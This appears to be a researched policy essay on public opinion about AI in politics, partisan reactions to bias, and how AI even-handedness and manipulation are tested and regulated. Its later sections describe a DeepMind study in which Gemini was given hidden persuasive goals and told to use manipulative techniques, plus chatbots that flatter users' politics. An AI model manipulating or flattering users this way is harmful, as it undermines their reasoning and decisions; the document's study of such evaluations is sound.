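In October 2026 the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, a trade group for campaign professionals, released a survey of 1,568 likely voters. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 95 percent found it unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said, and 93 percent found it unacceptable even with a notice disclosing the AI. Using AI to imitate the voice of the campaign's own candidate was unacceptable to 84 percent without a notice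 and 80 percent with one. For fundraising emails and texts, the figures were 51 and 46 percent.

Agreement as broad as 95 percent has to include supporters of both parties. If one party's supporters made up 40 percent of likely voters, and everyone who didn't call the fake video unacceptable belonged to that party, seven in eight of its supporters would still have called it unacceptable. But the 51 percent majority on fundraising emails could come mostly from one party.

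Disclosure rules are popular too. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,000 people on whether a campaign that uses AI "to write, edit, or generate campaign messages" should have to disclose it. Of the respondents, 73.7 percent answered "yes, always". Another 17.9 percent wanted disclosure only for images, video or audio, or only for misleading content, and 3.5 percent opposed any requirement.

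Campaign consultants seem to have more faith in disclosure than voters do. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that 20 percent of Republican consultants thought it ethical to produce an ad entirely with AI without telling the public, and 68 percent thought it ethical with disclosure. Among Democratic consultants, the shares were 11 and 56 percent. Much of the contrast with voters is probably because the consultants were judging AI-made ads in general, while the voters were judging a faked quotation.

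A Scripps News poll with Talker Research, also from October 2026, instead measured how many voters said AI political ads had fooled them during the campaign. The share was 40 percent according to Rafferty (2026), in *Scripps News poll*, and 43 percent in another version of the story, KSHB's *Scripps News poll* (2026). People can report only the fakes they later found out about, so the true share may be higher. The poll is also weak evidence of demand for rules, because someone can be annoyed at an ad without wanting a law against it.

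Three other surveys give results by party. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults in June and July whether government regulation of AI so far was "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount". For *Views on AI in elections* (2026), Verasight surveyed 1,000 people in March. The third survey, a 2023 poll reported by Florida Politics, was about whether it would be good or bad for presidential candidates to use AI in certain ways. The table shows percentages.

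| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 61 | 58 |
| Government has done too much | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate | 63 | 67 | 59 |
| Bad for candidates to create false images or videos (2023) | 90 | not reported | 85 |

Republicans and Democrats are close on everything except whether the government has done too little. Hardly anyone in either party said it had done too much, but Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it had done about the right amount (31 percent against 12 percent). In the summer of 2026 "the government" meant a Republican administration, so the question partly measured what people thought of Donald Trump. In a seven-country survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which did not tie the question to one government's record,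 neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted whether people agreed that AI requires regulation.

### What people mean by unbiased AI

Demand for neutral answers is harder to measure than demand for honest campaigns, because people define "bias" differently. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany in March 2024 for *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* Respondents rated "how important the following criteria are for you when choosing AI-enabled services" on a scale from 1 to 7.

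| Criterion | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Supporters of the Democratic Party and of Germany's Greens generally rated all four criteria as more important than supporters of other parties did. But the item on bias described it in terms of "fairness and equity" between groups of people, which is different from treating political parties alike, so these ratings don't establish that the left cares more about politically neutral AI. A Republican who dislikes left-leaning chatbots could give this item a low score because she associates the word "equity" with the left.

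The last criterion is closer to political slant, since it describes an AI that promotes a view of how society should be. People in both countries cared about it least, though the average ratings were still above the midpoint. Most people presumably think of their own values when they read "positive societal values", and the ratings might have been lower if the item had named someone else's values.

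People also doubt that today's AI is neutral. In a June 2026 poll of 2,585 people, reported in The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 57 percent of voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information. A Rainey Center poll described by Anchor Change found that about half of voters think AI tools are biased, and that 40 percent of those, or only about one voter in five, think the bias is liberal. People who call for unbiased AI may therefore want a company to change its chatbot in opposite directions.

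### Bias in institutions that should be neutral

People also say they want neutrality from other institutions. *When do we care about political neutrality?* (Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2018) cites a poll in which clear majorities of Republicans, independents and Democrats wanted congressional districts drawn with "no partisan bias whatsoever", even if a bias would win their own party more seats. The paper then reports three studies, with 886 participants in total, on how partisans react when they actually see bias.

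In the first study, 346 Israelis read a news article about Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who led a right-wing government. They rated whether it was biased for or against him, then said whether they would approve it or demand a correction if they were the editor. Among left-wing and right-wing voters, 6.1 percent of those who thought the article was neutral demanded a correction. The share was 20.6 percent among those who thought it favored their own side and 49.3 percent among those who thought it hurt their side. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how strong the bias seemed to participants.

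Everyone in that study read the same article, so the people who saw it as hostile may have differed from the others in many ways. The researchers avoided this problem in another study by randomly giving 344 Israelis either a pro-Netanyahu or an anti-Netanyahu article about his speech at the United Nations. The table shows the percentage who demanded a correction.

| Readers | Pro-Netanyahu article | Anti-Netanyahu article |
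|---|---|---|
| Left-wing voters | 30.6 | 25.0 |
| Right-wing voters | 13.2 | 54.6 |

Right-wing voters were 41 percentage points more likely to demand a correction when the article hurt their side than when it helped, compared with 6 points for left-wing voters. Some of this difference may reflect how slanted the articles were. On a 7-point scale where 4 meant neutral, readers placed the pro-Netanyahu article at 3.43 and the anti-Netanyahu one at 5.30, more than twice as far from the middle. If the anti-Netanyahu article drew more demands for correction from everyone, that would have widened the right's gap and narrowed the left's by the same amount. Averaging the two gaps cancels this effect and gives about 23 points.

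Among partisans who said the article favored their own side, 15.8 percent demanded a correction, compared with 12.5 percent of those who saw no bias and 50.5 percent of those who saw bias against their side. The first group had noticed the slant, so failing to detect it can't explain their leniency.

Some readers may have demanded corrections only because corrections would help their party. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan estimate that about 65 percent of the effect of reading a hostile article came from readers' perception that it was biased against them. This fits sincere indignation better than pure tactics, but it doesn't rule tactics out, since a tactical reader could also exaggerate the bias.

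The remaining study is the closest to AI because it concerned how a technology company selects information. In May 2016, a former worker claimed that Facebook staff routinely kept conservative news out of the site's "trending" section, which Facebook denied. The researchers asked 196 Americans to assume that the claim was true. Among those who considered this political bias, 91.5 percent of conservatives and 75.7 percent of liberals wanted Facebook to change how it selected the news. The two groups disagreed more about how serious it was, averaging 5.17 and 3.80 respectively on a 7-point scale.

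About a third of liberals didn't consider it bias, compared with 8 percent of conservatives. When these people are included, a little over half of all liberals wanted the change, compared with at least 84 percent of conservatives. Part of that difference may exist because conservatives judged Facebook more harshly in general, regardless of whom the bias favored. This can't be ruled out because there was no version in which Facebook suppressed liberal news.

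### Supporting a rule and enforcing it

The liberals in the Facebook study look much more principled than the Israeli readers, possibly because the liberals were judging a procedure and the readers a single article. Changing a procedure also protects you later, when your own side may be the victim, while correcting one favorable article only gives up an advantage. This explanation is a guess, since the studies also differed in country, topic and wording, but it fits the difference between supporting a rule on AI and wanting a regulator to enforce it against your own party.

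No poll or experiment appears to have measured opinion on an AI rule while varying which party the rule would hurt. The closest is the deepfake experiment by Jungherr and colleagues, which varied who had deceived voters. Its main policy question was about halting powerful AI, which would not obviously hurt one party more than the other.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Respondents would read that a regulator enforcing a ban on unlabeled deepfakes had forced a campaign to withdraw an effective ad five days before an election. The campaign's party would be chosen at random. Respondents would then say whether they want to keep the ban and, separately, whether the regulator acted fairly, since people might well support the ban and still resent the decision.

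No one has run that test, but abstract polls probably overstate how much people want rules enforced against their own side. In the nudge experiments, liberals and conservatives disagreed only when they were given a partisan cue, and there is no obvious reason AI rules would be different. But the polls probably don't overstate support for the rules themselves by nearly as much. After reading about their own party's deepfakes, partisans agreed more strongly that campaigns shouldn't use AI, and most liberals who saw bias at Facebook wanted to end it even though it helped them.

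Enforcement could then become selective even if the law is neutral, because many regulators rely on complaints from the public. Suppose people complained about AI manipulation at the rates at which Israeli partisans demanded corrections, in a state where 60 percent of voters support party A and 40 percent support party B. A chatbot that manipulates people on behalf of A would draw complaints from about 30 of every 100 voters who learn of it, and an identical chatbot working for B from about 37. The smaller party would face about a quarter more complaints for the same conduct. Leaving the decision to professionals may not help much, since the senior officials and mayors in the nudge experiments also had own-side gaps.

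An own-side gap doesn't have to weaken support for a common rule, though, and it may even strengthen it. Let h be how much harm a voter sees in the other side's manipulation, g how much she values her own side's, and q the share of all manipulation that comes from the other side. If a rule would stop both, she gains from it when

q × h > (1 − q) × g

A voter who disapproves of her own side's fakes, even mildly, has a g below zero and gains from the rule whatever q is. She gains more if she is more suspicious of the other side, so she can be quite partisan and still reliably support the rule. Shared distrust of AI also helps. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports that Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said distrust of AI is the one thing on which left and right seem to agree.

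The bargain is less likely to hold among voters who welcome their own side's fakes. In an invented case with h = 3 and g = 1, these voters gain from the rule only if q, the share of all manipulation that comes from the other side, is more than a quarter. Voters in both parties meet that condition when the parties behave alike, but Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 percent of the AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms. If deceptive ads were divided the same way, q would be 0.1 for Republican voters and 0.9 for Democratic voters. A Republican in this example would then oppose the rule and a Democrat would support it, even though they have the same attitudes.

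Federal law doesn't require campaigns to disclose AI, and Democrats wanted to change that if they won back Congress, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). Thirty states have their own disclosure laws, though courts have blocked two of them on free-speech grounds, according to the Campaign Trend Podcast. The podcast also describes research by a consultants' foundation that found an AI disclaimer made ads less credible, including ads made without AI. A labeling rule with the same terms for everyone would therefore do more damage to whichever party uses more AI. That party's voters could come to see the rule as an attack on them, even if they supported it in principle.

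### Testing whether an AI is even-handed

Manipulation-resistant AI is AI that companies design or test, or governments regulate, to keep it from manipulating its users and to make it hard for other people to manipulate anyone with it. One part of this is treating political parties even-handedly. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both published tests for even-handedness in late 2025.

Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might request an essay on why the Democratic approach to health care is better, and the other the same essay for the Republican approach. A Claude model grades whether the two answers are equally helpful and thorough, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether either is a refusal. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, wording each topic from five political angles, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative.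 One of its models checks the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, or amplifying the user's charged language. OpenAI found that strongly worded liberal prompts reduced its models' neutrality more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

A paired test can reveal a slant that users would miss if they saw only one answer. But equal treatment does not rule out manipulation. A chatbot could do well on symmetry while writing equally misleading essays for both parties or flattering every user's politics with the same enthusiasm. OpenAI's design is better suited to catching flattery because it varies the apparent politics of the person asking.

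In both tests, the company decides what counts as neutral and uses its own AI as the grader. Anthropic also tried other models as graders, including one from OpenAI, and released its test so others could run it. These steps should reassure experts more than voters. A voter who thinks AI leans liberal has little reason to trust an AI to judge whether it does, and she may see a slant even in a balanced answer if she thinks the facts support her side.

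An alternative is to let both sides judge. The balanced answers in Stray and colleagues' study won almost equal approval from liberals and conservatives, so a standard that both sides accept is at least possible. Results were also encouraging for a nonpartisan chatbot that gave voters in California and Texas information about the 2024 election. In an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters, those who used it rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased, according to *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026). However, approval is a weak standard because a chatbot can win it by avoiding uncomfortable facts, and people who approve of an answer may not have noticed what it left out.

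### Testing whether an AI manipulates

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe how Google DeepMind tests directly for manipulation. The researchers ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their view of an issue from 0 to 100, then exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal without those techniques and instructed it not to deceive people or invent facts. A comparison group read information cards instead.

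Afterwards, participants rated the issue again and decided whether to act on their view, in one task by committing money. The cards were also one-sided, so any extra change in the other groups should come from talking to the model, not just from hearing one side. The model changed beliefs and behavior. It also used manipulative techniques when told to, but how often it used them did not consistently predict its success.

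That finding is a reason to separate process harm from outcome harm, as Akbulut and colleagues do. Process harm occurs when an AI tries to get around people's reasoning, and outcome harm occurs when a person ends up with a belief or decision that is bad for them. The own-side gap matters much more for outcome harm. Evaluators can agree in advance on a list of techniques, such as false urgency, and look for them in a transcript whichever party benefits. They are much less likely to agree on whether a voter who comes to support school vouchers has been harmed, because supporters of vouchers would think she had learned something.

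Google DeepMind ran this test on its own model, which raises the same doubts about the judge as with OpenAI and Anthropic. But the researchers made the materials public, so a university or regulator could repeat the studies with equal numbers of people from each party. Any repeat should also report results separately for manipulation toward and away from participants' existing views, because an average could hide a model that manipulates mainly by reinforcing what people already think.

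### What the law covers and who applies it

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit people's vulnerabilities, in ways that seriously distort their behavior. But as Akbulut and colleagues note, the ban applies only when the practices "cause or are likely to cause" significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions damage to health and financial interests in particular. It is unclear whether tricking someone into voting for a different party would count. National authorities and courts would have to decide, and partisans are likely to disagree about this kind of harm.

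Article 50 requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and requires anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. These rules leave less to dispute, because an authority can establish whether a video is AI-made without deciding whether it was harmful or whether the party it targeted deserved it. Partisans can still argue over the lighter requirements for evidently satirical or artistic work, since a party's supporters will often be the first to call its deepfake a joke. A larger limitation is that the labels don't disclose the AI's purpose, and disclosing purpose was the only disclosure that reduced persuasion in the UK chatbot experiment.

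The EU's separate regulation on political advertising, in force for most purposes since October 2025, comes closer to requiring disclosure of purpose. Political ads must carry a label and show who paid for them, how much, and whether they targeted particular groups. The regulation also restricts the use of personal data for targeting. These rules apply with or without AI, and national regulators enforce them. The regulation may well cover a campaign's persuasive chatbot, but it is harder to apply to a general assistant that leans toward one party without a sponsor. Naming the sponsor could also make partisans trust their own side's message more.

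In the United States, the main federal rule on slanted AI is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that Trump signed in July 2025. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user requests them or can readily find out about them. This exception makes sense if the aim is to prevent manipulation, because users can then know about the slant. The order covers only government purchases, but companies may choose to adjust one model for everyone rather than keep a separate one for the government.

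The order's main example of ideological bias is diversity, equity and inclusion, a set of policies associated with the left. This gives people on the left reason to doubt that the order would protect them equally, even if its general terms are fair. Enforcement is also a problem, because federal agencies decide whether a model complies, with guidance from the White House budget office, and trust in those agencies evidently depends on who is president. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found that the share of Republicans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 percent. By 2026, most supporters of both parties did not have that level of trust.

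### Finding a judge both sides accept

Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan tentatively suggest that people from rival sides, perhaps with nonpartisans, should decide together how to respond to a case of bias. For AI, a panel with equal numbers from each party could review chatbot transcripts and complaints about deepfakes. The panel could deadlock, because each half could block action against its own side. Requiring a majority that includes members of both parties would guard against one-sided punishment, but it would still let a party protect its own campaign.

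Their other suggestion is to have partisans imagine how serious the bias would seem if it favored the other side. With chatbots, evaluators could actually reverse the bias. An auditor could take the hidden instructions of a campaign's chatbot, swap the names of the candidates and parties, and randomly give each panel member either the original or the swapped version. A member who doesn't know which version is real can't easily adjust her verdict to help her party. If the panel's verdicts still depended on who benefited, the auditor could measure the difference and correct for it by averaging the verdicts across the two versions.

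The method would work best for hidden instructions and manipulative techniques, which stay the same when the names change. It would work less well for a deepfake of a famous politician, whose record affects how plausible and damaging the fake is. It could not settle which facts a chatbot should treat as established. The method would suit rules against concealment better than rules against harm or ideological bias, because the panel would only have to decide what the AI did and whether its users had been told.
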